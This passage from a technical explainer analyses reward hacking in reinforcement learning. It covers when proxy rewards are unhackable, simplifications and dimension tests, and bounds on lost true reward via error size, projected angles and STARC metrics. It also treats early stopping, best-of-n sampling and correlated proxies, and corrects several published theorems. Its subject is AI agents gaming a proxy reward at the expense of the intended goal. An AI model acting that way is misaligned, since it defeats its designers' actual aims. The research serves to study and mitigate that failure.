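If R₁ is trivial, any non-trivial reward works as R₂. Otherwise, Skalse and colleagues gradually turn R₁ into −R₁ and let R₂ be the reward at the first point where a strict preference of R₁ becomes a tie. Each policy's value is F(π)·R, so it changes continuously with the entries of R. Every strict preference of R₁ has flipped by the end of the path, so the two policies' values must be equal somewhere along it. There are finitely many pairs of policies, so there is a first such point. No pair has swapped places by then, so R₁ and R₂ are unhackable. They aren't equivalent, because R₂ ties two policies that R₁ ranks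 differently.

R₂ could still be trivial if all the strict preferences became ties at once. This happens on the straight path from R₁ to −R₁, which passes through a table of zeros halfway. A detour through a third reward Q avoids the trivial rewards. Let v₁ be the difference between the visit counts of two policies that R₁ ranks differently. Since the visit counts don't all lie on one line, another pair of policies has a difference v₂ that isn't a multiple of v₁. Choose Q so that Q·v₁ = 0 and Q·v₂ = 1. Every reward on the straight lines from R₁ to Q and from Q to −R₁ has the form xR₁ + yQ, with x and y not both 0. Such a reward is never trivial, because it ranks the first pair of policies strictly if x isn't 0 and the second pair strictly if x is 0.

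In the two-state environment, let Q give a reward of 1 for leaving state 1 and 0 otherwise. Halfway from the true reward to Q, the values of π₀₀ and π₀₁ become equal at 0.5, while π₁₁ has value 1.5 and π₁₀ has value 2.5. This halfway reward is half the proxy from the earlier example. That proxy is hackable over all stochastic policies, but it is a useful unhackable proxy of the kind Theorem 2 provides for the deterministic ones.

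The deterministic policies also allow much more error in the proxy. Suppose the proxy matches the true reward in the other three entries and gives a reward of x for leaving state 1, where the true reward is 1.

| Policy | π₀₀ | π₀₁ | π₁₁ | π₁₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | x/2 | 1 | 3 | 3 + x |

The four policies keep their strict order for every x between 0 and 2. The two worst policies tie at x = 2, and the two best tie at x = 0. Only values outside this range produce a reversal, but over all stochastic policies, x has to be exactly 1 to avoid one.

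### Why the visit counts must not lie on one line

The original Theorem 2 required only two policies with different visit counts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* showed in May 2026 that this is not enough. Suppose the set contains just two policies, π and π′, and π has a higher value than π′ under the true reward. A proxy can only rank π above π′, rank π′ above π, or rank them equally.

| Proxy | Relation to the true reward |
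|---|---|
| Prefers π | Equivalent |
| Prefers π′ | Hackable |
| Ties them | Trivial |

If the policies' visit counts all lie on one line, every unhackable proxy is either equivalent to the true reward or trivial, no matter how many policies there are. Suppose an agent has one state and two actions, and its policies choose left with probability 0, 0.3, 0.7 or 1. Every reward then ranks the policies by how often they go left, ranks them in the opposite order, or ties them all.

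The original proof miscounted the conditions for a reward to be trivial. A reward is trivial if all policies have the same value under it, whatever that value is. The proof treated the value as fixed, which added one condition too many. With two policies, the only condition is R·(F(π) − F(π′)) = 0. The rewards that satisfy it form a hyperplane between those that rank π higher and those that rank π′ higher, so every path from R₁ to −R₁ crosses it. When the visit counts don't lie on one line, there are at least two conditions, and a path can avoid the trivial rewards.

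The correction is small because, for the full set of deterministic policies, it excludes only environments with one state and two actions. Three policies can be enough for a useful unhackable proxy to exist. In a three-armed bandit, the three deterministic policies can be ordered in 13 ways, counting ties. A true reward that ranks a above b above c is unhackable with respect to four of these orderings: its own, the one that ties all three, the one that ties a and b above c, and the one that puts a above a tie between b and c.

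*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* proves that, under its assumptions, a learned proxy is unhackable on a set of only two policies, the proxy's optimal policy and a reference policy. If the proxy gives the optimal policy a strictly higher value than the reference, the optimal policy is at least as good under the true reward. The result doesn't cover any other policy that training might produce.

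Theorem 2 has no general counterpart for errors in a world model. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a counterexample with two states, each equally likely to be the starting state. The reward is 1 for action 0 in state 0 or action 1 in state 1, and 0 otherwise. The permitted policies are π₀₁, π₀₀ and π₁₀. Whatever the transition probabilities are, π₀₁ earns 1 at every step and π₁₀ earns nothing. The value of π₀₀ falls strictly between theirs, because it earns 1 at the first step from state 0 and nothing at the first step from state 1. All transition models therefore rank the three policies in the same order, which makes them equivalent on this set, so no pair of them is unexploitable in a nontrivial way. The example is harmless, since using the wrong model wouldn't change which policy the agent prefers. The paper leaves open which conditions would guarantee a nontrivial unexploitable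 pair.

### Simplifications

A simplification is an unhackable proxy that turns some strict preferences into ties but never breaks a tie. Formally, R₂ is a simplification of R₁ on a set of policies if

- J₁(π) < J₁(π′) implies J₂(π) ≤ J₂(π′),
- J₁(π) = J₁(π′) implies J₂(π) = J₂(π′), and
- at least one pair of policies ties under R₂ but not under R₁.

This is the closest formal match to leaving out details. Two simplifications of the same reward are always unhackable with respect to each other. If one of them ranks π strictly above π′, so does the original reward, so the other simplification can't rank π′ above π. In the two-state environment, this applies to the rewards with x = 0 and x = 2. But two rewards that share a simplification may be hackable, because a trivial reward simplifies every non-trivial one.

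Theorem 2 doesn't guarantee a simplification, because its path may break ties in the true reward. Theorem 3 gives a test for whether a non-trivial simplification exists.

**Theorem 3.** Take a finite set of policies, and let D be the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains their visit counts. Group the policies that tie under the true reward, and take the differences between visit counts within each group. Let D′ be the number of linearly independent vectors among these differences. The true reward has a non-trivial simplification on the set if and only if

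D′ ≤ D − 2.

In the proof, D numbers determine how a reward's value varies across the flat space. A simplification has to keep every tie, so its value can't change along any of the D′ independent directions, which leaves D − D′ numbers free.

If at least two numbers are free, some path from the true reward to its negative keeps all the ties and avoids the trivial rewards. The first new tie on this path gives a simplification. If only one number is free, every reward that keeps the ties ranks the policies as some multiple of the true reward does. A positive multiple is equivalent to the true reward, zero is trivial, and a negative multiple reverses its ranking. If no number is free, the true reward is trivial.

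D′ depends more on how varied the ties are than on how many there are. If an agent can pass an obstacle on either side without losing reward, many pairs of policies may tie. But if the difference in visit counts is the same for every pair, together the pairs add only one to D′.

If no two policies tie, D′ is 0, so a simplification exists whenever D is at least 2. Skalse and colleagues state this case as Corollary 3 but require only two policies, so the corollary needs the same correction as Theorem 2.

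### Checking the dimension test

In the published Theorem 3, "dim" means the number of linearly independent vectors, which is one too many for visit counts. The entries of every visit-count table add up to 1/(1 − γ), so the flat space that contains these tables misses the origin. A flat space of dimension D that misses the origin contains D + 1 linearly independent vectors, just as a line in the plane that misses the origin contains two. Taken literally, the published test would accept D′ ≤ D − 1. The miscount in Theorem 2 has the same source.

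The two-state environment shows the difference. The visit counts of its four deterministic policies satisfy

F(π₀₀) + F(π₁₁) = 1.5·F(π₀₁) + 0.5·F(π₁₀).

Both sides equal (1.5, 0.5, 0.5, 1.5). Three of the tables are linearly independent and the fourth is a linear combination of them, so the literal count is 3. But the four points form a flat quadrilateral, so D is 2.

The ordering π₀₀ = π₀₁ < π₁₁ < π₁₀ has one tied pair, so D′ is 1. With D = 2, the test's condition is 1 ≤ 0, which fails, correctly ruling out any further simplification. With 3 in place of D, the condition becomes 1 ≤ 1, which holds and wrongly implies that a further simplification exists.

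To see which answer is right, take the dot product of the equation with any reward:

J(π₀₀) + J(π₁₁) = 1.5·J(π₀₁) + 0.5·J(π₁₀).

If π₀₀ and π₀₁ tie, the value of π₁₁ must be halfway between their shared value and the value of π₁₀. Any further tie makes all four values equal, which is the trivial simplification.

Skalse and colleagues wrote software to enumerate the orderings in this environment, and its results agree. Reward functions can represent only 12 of the 24 strict orderings of the four policies. For example, no reward function ranks both π₀₀ and π₁₁ below both π₀₁ and π₁₀, because the two sides of the equation would then be unequal. They also found that tying any three policies always ties the fourth. This also follows from the equation, because the coefficients on each side add up to 2.

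In the workshop version of the paper, Skalse and colleagues count 24 representable orderings, 12 of them with ties, not counting the ordering in which all policies tie. These numbers follow from the pair of gains in the previous section, whose direction determines the ordering. Each of the six pairs of policies ties when the gains lie on a particular line through the origin. The six lines cut the plane into 12 sectors, one for each strict ordering, and the 12 rays between the sectors correspond to the orderings with one tie.

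Each sector has two edges, so each strict ordering has exactly two non-trivial simplifications. For the true reward, these are the orderings at x = 0 and x = 2. The middle two policies, π₀₁ and π₁₁, can't tie because that would put π₀₀ halfway between π₁₁ and π₁₀, but π₀₀ has to stay at the bottom. The paper's main text suggests that only one pair can tie in each ordering, but its appendix lists both simplifications.

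### The cleaning robot

Skalse and colleagues also give a more familiar example. A robot decides which of three rooms to clean: the attic, bedroom and kitchen. Its reward is the sum of the rewards for the rooms it cleans, so three numbers specify it. The true reward is [1, 1, 1], and the designer considers leaving one or two rooms out of the proxy reward.

| What the robot cleans | True reward [1, 1, 1] | Proxy [1, 1, 0] | Proxy [1, 0, 0] |
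|---|---|---|---|
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Kitchen | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| All three rooms | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Attic, half of the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the robot's choice is deterministic, the proxy [1, 1, 0] is unhackable. Switching to a choice with a higher proxy value gains at least 1 from the attic and bedroom and loses at most 1 from the kitchen. The proxy [1, 0, 0] is hackable because it gives the attic alone a higher value than the bedroom and kitchen together.

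Even the safe proxy gives the robot no reason to clean the kitchen, and it fails once the robot can randomise. If the robot switches from cleaning the kitchen to cleaning the attic half of the time and nothing otherwise, the proxy value rises from 0 to 0.5 and the true value falls from 1 to 0.5. Even if the robot cleans the attic only one day in a thousand and nothing on the other days, its proxy value is 0.001 per day, which is still higher than the 0 for cleaning the kitchen every day.

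The proxy [1, 1, 0] is not a simplification of the true reward, because it breaks the tie between the attic and the kitchen. A proxy that kept the true reward's ties would have to assign the same value to every room. If that value is positive, the proxy is equivalent to the true reward, and if it is zero, the proxy is trivial. So as long as rewards are sums over rooms, [1, 1, 1] has no non-trivial simplification.

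A true reward of [1, 2, 4] does have a nontrivial simplification, because all eight sets of rooms have different values. Dropping the attic gives [0, 2, 4], which ties pairs of neighbouring sets but reverses none. Dropping the bedroom as well simplifies the reward further, to [0, 0, 4]. The dimension test applies with the lists of rooms in place of visit counts. Those lists are the corners of a cube, so D is 3, and each dropped room adds one to D′. After two rooms are dropped, D′ is 2 and only the trivial simplification is left.

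The sum over rooms also means that a tie between two sets of cleaned rooms forces ties between others. Suppose the designer wants to ignore the attic only when the other two rooms are clean. Then cleaning all three rooms must be worth the same as cleaning just the bedroom and kitchen, so the attic's reward has to be 0. Cleaning the attic then adds nothing, whatever else the robot cleans, and the cube flattens into a square.

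A proxy can also simplify the true reward by ignoring differences in importance. Suppose the true rewards for cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen are 1, 1.5 and 2. A proxy that gives 1 for each room is unhackable if the robot can only follow deterministic policies. If the kitchen's true reward rises to 3, the proxy becomes hackable, because it gives a higher reward for cleaning the attic and bedroom than for cleaning only the kitchen, while the true reward is lower (2.5 versus 3).

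Skalse and colleagues suggest as a rule of thumb that omissions are safe if everything left out matters less in total than any single thing kept. This isn't always enough. Suppose the true rewards for cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen are [3, 2, 1.5] and the proxy is [3, 2, 0]. This proxy follows the rule, since the kitchen is worth less than either of the other rooms. But the proxy prefers the attic alone to the bedroom and kitchen (3 against 2), while the true reward prefers the bedroom and kitchen (3.5 against 3). When the proxy keeps the other rewards exact, the omitted total must be no larger than the smallest positive gap between the values of any two sets of the remaining rooms. Here that gap is 1, and the omitted total is 1.5. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that there is no obvious simple rule and that a designer has to compare the sets of rooms.

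### Infinite sets without an open subset

Some sets of policies are infinite but contain no open set, so neither Theorem 1 nor Theorem 2 covers them. Skalse and colleagues give two examples with opposite results, and the three-armed bandit from earlier illustrates both. The true rewards for arms a, b and c are 1, 0.5 and 0, and the proxy rewards are 1, 0 and 0.

Suppose the agent can either always pick a or mix b and c in any proportion. Always picking a has a value of 1 under both rewards, while every mixture of b and c has a proxy value of 0 and a true value of at most 0.5. The two rewards never rank two of these policies in opposite orders, so the proxy is unhackable, and it is also a non-trivial simplification.

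Suppose the agent may mix any two of the actions, but never all three. If we draw the policies as a triangle with the actions at its corners, the permitted policies are its three sides. The agent can again switch from "always b" to a mixture of 40% a and 60% c, which is a reversal. No other simplification works either. Under the true reward, b ties with an even mixture of a and c, so a simplification must put b's reward halfway between theirs, which makes it either equivalent to the true reward or trivial.

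The conference paper prints the same formula for both sets by mistake. In the workshop version, Skalse and colleagues give the three sides correctly.

Both sets are made of line segments, so dimension doesn't explain the difference between them. Each pair of the triangle's corners is joined by a side, so the sides contain every mixture that the mixture proof requires. In the other set, the best policy is isolated from the other policies. There is still no general test for whether a useful unhackable proxy exists on an infinite policy set without an open subset.

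### How much the finite result helps

Skalse himself doubts that the result for finite policy sets will help much in practice. He argues that it holds essentially because a small perturbation of the true reward can produce a different reward that is almost the same on the given policies.

The number of policies supports his view. An environment with 100 states and 4 actions has 4¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies, or about 10⁶⁰, so some neighbouring values differ by at most about 10⁻⁶⁰ of the range between the lowest and highest values. Most changes to the reward would therefore reverse the order of some pair of policies almost immediately. A proxy that stops at the first tie still has to rank nearly all the other pairs correctly, so it saves the designer very little work.

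The objection is weaker when there are only a few options. Leaving the kitchen out of [1, 1, 1] changes the reward a lot, and a designer can check every pair of the eight sets of rooms. But this check is valid only if the robot never randomises.

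## How much true reward can be lost?

The theorem guarantees that a reversal exists, but training may never reach it, and the loss could be too small to matter. How much true reward can be lost depends on the error in the proxy, how far the policy moves, and the structure of the environment.

### A bound from the largest error

Suppose the proxy and the true reward differ by at most ε in every entry. A policy's visit counts add up to 1/(1 − γ), so its two values differ by at most ε/(1 − γ). Now take a reversal in which the agent switches from π′ to π. The true loss is J₁(π′) − J₁(π), the proxy gain is J₂(π) − J₂(π′), and together they come to

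[J₁(π′) − J₂(π′)] + [J₂(π) − J₁(π)] ≤ 2ε/(1 − γ).

A very close proxy is therefore hackable, but the possible loss is small. In the two-state environment, suppose the proxy gives 1.01 for leaving state 1, where the true reward is 1. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.5, no reversal can lower the true value by more than 0.04, while true values range from 0.5 to 4. Even under full optimisation, the proxy's best policy falls short of the true optimum by at most 2ε/(1 − γ), because its proxy value is at least as high as that of the truly optimal policy.

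For larger errors, the bound can greatly overestimate the possible loss. The earlier proxy, which gives a reward of 2 for leaving state 1, has ε = 1, so the bound is 4, more than the whole range of true values. Subtracting 0.5 from every entry of the proxy doesn't change how it ranks policies, but it reduces the errors to at most 0.5, which lowers the bound to 2.

The worst reversal loses just under 0.75 of true value, or 21% of the range. It starts from π₁₁, which has value 3 under both rewards, and switches to a mixture that draws π₁₀ slightly more than half the time and π₀₀ otherwise. The mixture has a proxy value just above 3 and a true value just above 2.25. Plotting each policy's true value against its proxy value shows that no reversal is worse. The policies fill a quadrilateral in which true values at the same proxy value differ by at most 0.75. The lowest true value rises with the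 proxy value, so the worst loss shrinks as the proxy gain grows.

### The angle between two rewards

The largest error in the table is a crude measure, because potential shaping can change every entry without changing how the reward ranks policies. Karwowski and colleagues instead use the projected angle θ, which is the angle between two rewards after removing the part of each that doesn't affect the policy ordering. For non-trivial rewards, the angle is 0 exactly when they rank all policies in the same order, and 180 degrees when they rank them in opposite orders.

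In the two-state environment, the true reward (0, 3, 1, 1) is the sum of a shaping term, (1.5, 2, 0.5, 1), and a projected reward, (−1.5, 1, 0.5, 0). The proxy (0, 3, 2, 1) has the projected reward (−1.6, 1.2, 0.8, −0.4). The two projected rewards have a dot product of 4 and lengths of about 1.87 and 2.19, so the cosine of the angle θ between them is about 0.976 and θ is about 12.6 degrees.

The angle limits the loss. A change of policy that raises the proxy value moves the visit counts in a direction less than 90 degrees from the projected proxy. That direction is less than 90° + θ from the projected true reward. If the visit counts move a distance D, and θ is at most 90 degrees, the true loss is therefore less than

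(length of the projected true reward) × D × sin θ.

The two most distant policies here, π₀₀ and π₁₁, are about 2.24 apart, which limits the loss to 0.91. The worst actual loss, 0.75, is not much smaller.

Keeping the agent near a trusted policy limits how much true reward a reversal can lose. If the agent can move the visit counts at most r from those of the trusted policy, no reversal starting there can lower the true value by more than the formula gives with D = r. Some loss is still possible, because a step of length r in the explicit reversing direction lowers the true value by r·sin(θ/2) times the length of the projected true reward. For example, a step of length 0.5 from the policy that flips a fair coin in both states lowers the true value by about 0.10 and raises the proxy value by about 0.12. Both changes are proportional to the length of the step, so they halve if the permitted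 distance is halved.

The projected angle belongs to a family of distances called STARC metrics, short for "standardised reward comparison". Each of them removes shaping and redistribution from both rewards, scales what is left to a standard size and measures the remaining difference. Skalse and colleagues prove two guarantees for a STARC distance d in any fixed environment:

- If the proxy ranks π at least as high as π′, switching from π′ to π loses at most U·d of the range of true values.
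- Some such switch loses at least L·d of that range.

The constants U and L are positive and depend on the environment but not on the two rewards. A small distance is therefore necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss, and any other distance with both guarantees agrees with STARC up to constant factors. In a test on 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments, one STARC metric had a correlation of 0.856 with the loss, compared with 0.778 for EPIC, an older distance. The test measured the loss only between optimal policies, which is a narrower comparison than the guarantees cover.

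### A small angle with a total loss

The constant U can be large. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives an example with three states: a common state, an instrumental goal and a terminal goal. The agent earns nothing in the common state, −1 at the instrumental goal and a large reward M at the terminal goal. It can reach the terminal goal only through the instrumental one, and afterwards it returns to the common state, where attempts to leave rarely succeed. The designer wants the highest average reward per step.

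Suppose M is 100 and an attempt to leave the common state succeeds one time in a thousand. A full cycle then takes 1,002 steps on average and gives a total reward of 99, or about 0.1 per step. Suppose also that the proxy gives a reward of 5 at the instrumental goal instead of −1. Under the proxy, an agent that stays there gets 5 per step, while the full cycle gives 105/1,002, or about 0.1. The best policy under the proxy is therefore to stay at the instrumental goal forever, which gives a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible.

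Average true rewards range only from −1 to about 0.1, so a bound based on the size of the error rules nothing out, even though an error of 6 is small beside a reward of 100. The angle between the two rewards doesn't give a useful guarantee either. The rewards are only 3 degrees apart when measured on how often the agent visits each of the three states, so a guarantee of the form U·sin θ would need U to be at least 19.

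This happens because the agent can't visit the terminal goal often, which makes the set of achievable frequencies a flat triangle. The true reward is nearly perpendicular to the triangle's long side, so tilting the reward slightly can move the best corner from one end of that side to the other. The example uses average rewards, but the agent makes the same choice with a discount factor close enough to 1.

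This kind of error is likely. People often choose a state for what it leads to, but a standard method of learning rewards from choices treats the choice as evidence that the state is good in itself. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps this way, the learned reward equals the state's long-run value plus a constant. In the three-state example, this learned reward again produces the worst policy.

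### How often does training lower the true reward?

Karwowski and colleagues tested what happens in ordinary training runs, rather than in the worst case, using small environments where they could compute the true reward exactly. These were grids up to 14 cells wide, grids with a cliff along one edge, trees, and random environments with up to 512 states. For each environment, they drew two random reward functions and set a fraction of their entries to zero. One served as the true reward, and ten blends of the two served as proxies. They then trained on each proxy with increasing optimisation pressure.

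The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 data points. Nearly every blend that contains some of the second reward is hackable, so most hackable proxies in this experiment did not cause such a fall.

The 19.3% isn't an estimate for real projects, because designers don't create proxies by mixing the true reward with random numbers. It also counts drops of any size, and small drops were much more common than large ones, but it excludes runs in which the true reward fell from the start. In follow-up experiments, the size of the drop had a correlation of 0.29 with the angle between the rewards and only 0.07 with the discount factor. The number of states made no significant difference.

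The set of achievable visit counts has flat faces. Suppose training follows the steepest route up the proxy within this set. In the interior, that route runs parallel to the projected proxy, so the true value also rises if θ is below 90 degrees. When the route reaches a face, it has to turn and continue along the face. The true value then falls if the new direction is more than 90 degrees from the projected true reward. Each turn lowers the proxy gain per unit of distance or leaves it unchanged, so later stretches are riskier.

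### Stopping before the fall

The same geometry gives a rule for when to stop. If the true reward is at most θ away from the proxy, it can fall on a stretch only if that stretch is more than 90° − θ from the projected proxy. This happens exactly when the proxy gain per unit of distance is below

sin θ × (length of the projected proxy).

Training should stop at the first stretch below this threshold. The published pseudocode reverses the inequality, but the theorem and its corollary are correct.

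In the two-state environment, the threshold is 0.218 × 2.19, or about 0.48. The reversal from π₀₁ to the policy (0.05, 0) raises the proxy by 0.29 over a distance of 1.20, or 0.24 per unit. This is below the threshold, so the rule forbids the move. The steepest route from the fair-coin policy has two stretches, which gain 2.19 and 1.07 per unit. Both gains are above the threshold, so the rule permits both stretches, and the agent reaches π₁₀, the best policy under both rewards.

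The early-stopping rule prevented every drop in true reward in the experiments, but it also gave up a considerable share of true reward, shown in the table. Where there are two figures, they come from two ways of applying optimisation pressure.

| Environment | Average loss | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 10% | 0.1% |
| Tree | 20–21% | 9–10% |
| Grid | 29–31% | 21–22% |
| Grid with a rewarded path | 41% | 36–37% |
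| Cliff | 44% | 42–44% |

The rule loses potential gains in true reward because it stops as soon as any reward within θ of the proxy would fall, even if the true reward would keep rising. Even among runs where the true reward dropped, the fitted trend suggests that stopping early helped only when the drop exceeded about a fifth of the range. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the rule for cases where avoiding a drop is essential.

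The guarantee also requires an upper bound on θ, which the designer must choose without knowing the true reward. If the bound is too small, the guarantee no longer holds, and if it is too large, training stops sooner than necessary. The angle is also hard to estimate. For example, *STARC* reports an estimated distance of 0.90 between a reward and its shaped copy, which corresponds to an angle of roughly 53 degrees when the correct angle is 0.

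One remedy is to ask for more information at the stopping point. Karwowski and colleagues prove that if each request brings a better proxy and a smaller bound on θ, and the bound tends to 0, training ends at the true optimum. They also give an objective for maximising the worst true value over all rewards within θ. Both methods need visit counts, which take a lot of computation in large environments. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses a discriminator, a model trained to tell one policy's behaviour from another's, to estimate them for its own worst-case training.

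### Choosing among a language model's answers

Later work examines a simpler form of optimisation, best-of-n sampling. A language model writes n answers, and the system keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Raising n increases the optimisation pressure without any training.

According to a theorem by Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, the true reward changes direction at most once as n grows. It may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. This would make the best n easy to find from a sample of answers with known true rewards.

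As printed, the theorem covers any bounded, non-negative true reward, and that is too broad. Let u be an answer's rank under the proxy, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, and suppose the true reward is 13u − 23u² + 12u³. Its expected value under best-of-n is

13n/(n + 1) − 23n/(n + 2) + 12n/(n + 3).

This is 1.83 for n = 1, 1.97 for n = 2, 1.88 for n = 10 and 1.97 for n = 100, so it rises, falls and rises again. For best-of-n, the conclusion does hold if the true reward itself changes direction at most once as u goes from 0 to 1. A designer who can't assume this should also check values of n beyond the first peak.

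How far selection can usefully go depends on the data behind the proxy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, model true rewards as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The proxy learns from M comparisons between answers, and K is the permitted Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model. If each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability p, the expected gain in true reward is at most

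σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Once K passes the logarithm, more optimisation can't raise this limit. Doubling the comparisons justifies only about 0.7 more units of divergence.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and trained smaller proxies on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain, compared with 99.0% for a curve in log M and only 80.3% for one in √M. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the peak gain grows slowly than that it grows as √(log M) specifically.

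The formula sets an upper limit on the gain but doesn't predict a loss. In the proof that this limit is nearly achievable, the proxy is the expected true reward given the comparisons, so maximising it never lowers the expected true reward. The normal distribution also matters. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) describes earlier results in which the outcome depends on whether extreme values are more common in the goal or in the proxy's error.

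*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion for agents with a vast number of possible outcomes. Unless the proxy carries an astronomical number of bits of information about the true reward, a capable enough agent does worse by maximising the proxy than by following a policy chosen without any such information. An agent with sufficiently limited capabilities can beat that baseline even if the proxy carries few bits. The paper calls this Goldilocks' Law.

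Proxy errors can also waste training time without causing a reversal. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) considers a bad answer that the model initially gives more often than the best one. If the proxy scores the bad answer above the model's current average but below the best answer, training can stall near the bad answer for a long time. The best answer still scores highest, so the harm depends on where training starts.

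### A safe horizon for imperfect world models

An error in the transition probabilities can do more damage than a reward error of the same size. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* sets a tolerance t and calls two models t-exploitable if some pair of policies has opposite orders under them, with a gap of more than t under each. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1. Let δ be the model error, the most by which the two models can disagree about the probability of any set of next states after the same action. Then no pair of policies breaches the tolerance as long as the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is at most

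H = [(1 + t) + √((1 − t)² + 4t/δ)] / 2.

For a tolerance of 1 and a model error of 0.01, this is (2 + √400)/2 = 11, which corresponds to a discount factor of about 0.91.

The proof adds two value gaps, as the bound for rewards does. With horizon h, the two models' values for any policy differ by at most

B = h − h/(1 + (h − 1)δ).

The two gaps in a reversal therefore add up to at most 2B, so they can't both exceed t if B ≤ t. When h = 11 and δ = 0.01, B = 11 − 11/1.1 = 1.

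No horizon longer than this is safe in general. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step until it falls into a state that pays nothing from then on. One action is safe and the other causes a fall with probability 0.01, but the two models disagree about which is which. At a horizon of 11, always taking the safe action is worth 11 and always taking the risky one is worth 10. The models therefore rank the two policies in opposite orders, each by a gap of exactly 1, and both gaps grow with the horizon.

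The bound allows the real loss to exceed the tolerance. If the gap under the learned model is tiny, it allows a real loss of almost 2B, which is 2 here. A designer who can't accept a loss above 1 should require B to be at most 0.5.

The corresponding limit for rewards is much looser. If the entries of two reward tables differ by at most 0.01, the two gaps can't both exceed 1 unless the horizon is longer than 100. The reward bound grows in proportion to the horizon, while B grows roughly with the square of the horizon when δ is small, because a wrong transition also changes which states the agent visits later.

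## Is this definition of hacking too strict?

A proxy is hackable if even one switch between policies raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward, however small the loss and however unlikely training is to make that switch. Skalse and colleagues cite 2022 experiments in which Alexander Pan and colleagues wrote flawed proxies for nine settings. Optimising the proxy led to reward hacking in five settings but not in the other four. Almost every flawed proxy is hackable, so a designer can't use the definition to distinguish the two groups.

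Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and defend it as a starting point for further theory. Later papers have proposed weaker standards, but each covers fewer policies or requires extra information.

### Policies that no optimiser would find

In every reversal, one policy has the lower proxy value and the higher true value, and that policy may be so complex that training would never find it. Skalse and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns to wash dishes. A policy that solved climate change but left the plates dirty would have a low proxy value and a high true value, so it would form a reversal with any decent dishwashing policy. This reversal is harmless because training an agent to wash dishes will not produce a policy that solves climate change.

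They add that simple policies of this kind matter because an agent may find one early in training, and the good results may lead the designer to trust the proxy. Further optimisation then raises the proxy value and lowers the true value.

The theorem doesn't depend on far-fetched policies either. By Theorem 1, a useful proxy that isn't equivalent to the true reward has reversals in every small neighbourhood of a policy that tries every action. Even if we excluded the climate-solving policy, there would still be reversals among ordinary ways of washing dishes. The objection does show that anyone counting reversals should give some less weight than others.

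### Ignoring small or unlikely reversals

Skalse and colleagues suggest two looser versions of the definition. Under the approximate version, a reversal counts only if the two policies' true values differ by more than a tolerance ε. In the two-state environment, the proxy that gives a reward of 2 for leaving state 1 is unhackable by this standard at ε = 0.75, because its worst reversal lowers the true value by just under 0.75.

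With a tolerance ε, useful proxies no longer have to be exact. By the earlier bound, a proxy whose entries are all within e of the true ones meets the relaxed definition whenever ε is at least 2e/(1 − γ). The acceptable proxies then fill a region with volume, so a small error in any entry is allowed. But the designer has to decide how much loss of true reward is acceptable and find a way to bound it.

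The probabilistic version would measure how many pairs of policies the proxy puts in the wrong order. In the three-action example, the true rewards for a, b and c are 1, 0.5 and 0, and the proxy rewards are 1, 0 and 0. Suppose we draw two policies uniformly at random from all policies. The changes in the three action probabilities between them add up to zero, so one change has the opposite sign to the other two. The proxy misorders the pair exactly when b's change is the one with the opposite sign and the probability of c changes by more than the probability of a. The chance of this is 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6.

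If the first policy is "always b" instead, half of all policies form a reversal with it. The probability of a reversal therefore depends heavily on where training starts and which policies it visits. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that this version would need assumptions about the optimiser that the strict definition does not need.

### A base policy as the standard

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, call the demand for unhackability "clearly too restrictive". They want a definition of reward hacking to separate reasonable proxies from rewards that have nothing to do with the goal. For example, maximising the negative of the true reward gives terrible results, but nobody would describe that as hacking a proxy. They also want the definition to set a threshold for bad performance, since an agent that performs only moderately well hasn't necessarily hacked anything.

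They use a base policy, such as ordinary human driving, for both purposes. A reward is a correlated proxy if its correlation r with the true reward is positive over the states and actions the base policy visits, weighted by how often it visits them. Reward hacking occurs if a policy optimised for such a proxy has a lower true value than the base policy. The proxy is hackable if this is true of one of its optimal policies.

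If the base policy flips a fair coin in both states of the two-state environment, it visits all four state-action pairs equally often. The proxy that gives a reward of 2 for leaving state 1 then has a correlation of 0.92 with the true reward. The proxy's best policy, π₁₀, has a true value of 4, compared with 2.5 for the base policy. The proxy is therefore hackable under the original definition but not under the new one.

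Rewards learned from data often qualify as correlated proxies. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if a learned reward's mean squared error over the base policy's visits is at most a fraction ε of the true reward's variance, then its correlation r with the true reward is at least 1 − ε. The proxy can still be wrong by any amount in situations that the base policy never reaches.

### What the correlation guarantees

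Optimisation can lead the agent into exactly those situations, where the correlation no longer holds. Laidlaw and colleagues limit the damage by penalising differences in visit counts. Multiply each policy's visit counts by 1 − γ, so that they add up to 1, and call the results f for the new policy and f_b for the base policy. The chi-squared divergence between them is

χ² = Σₛ,ₐ (f(s, a) − f_b(s, a))² / f_b(s, a).

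It grows quickly when the new policy often does things that the base policy rarely does. Let σ₁ and σ₂ be the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards over the base policy's visits. Measure each policy's gain over the base policy in average reward per step, which is its gain in value times 1 − γ. Then

(true gain)/σ₁ ≥ [(proxy gain)/σ₂ − √((1 − r²)·χ²)] / r,

provided that the new policy never does anything that the base policy never does.

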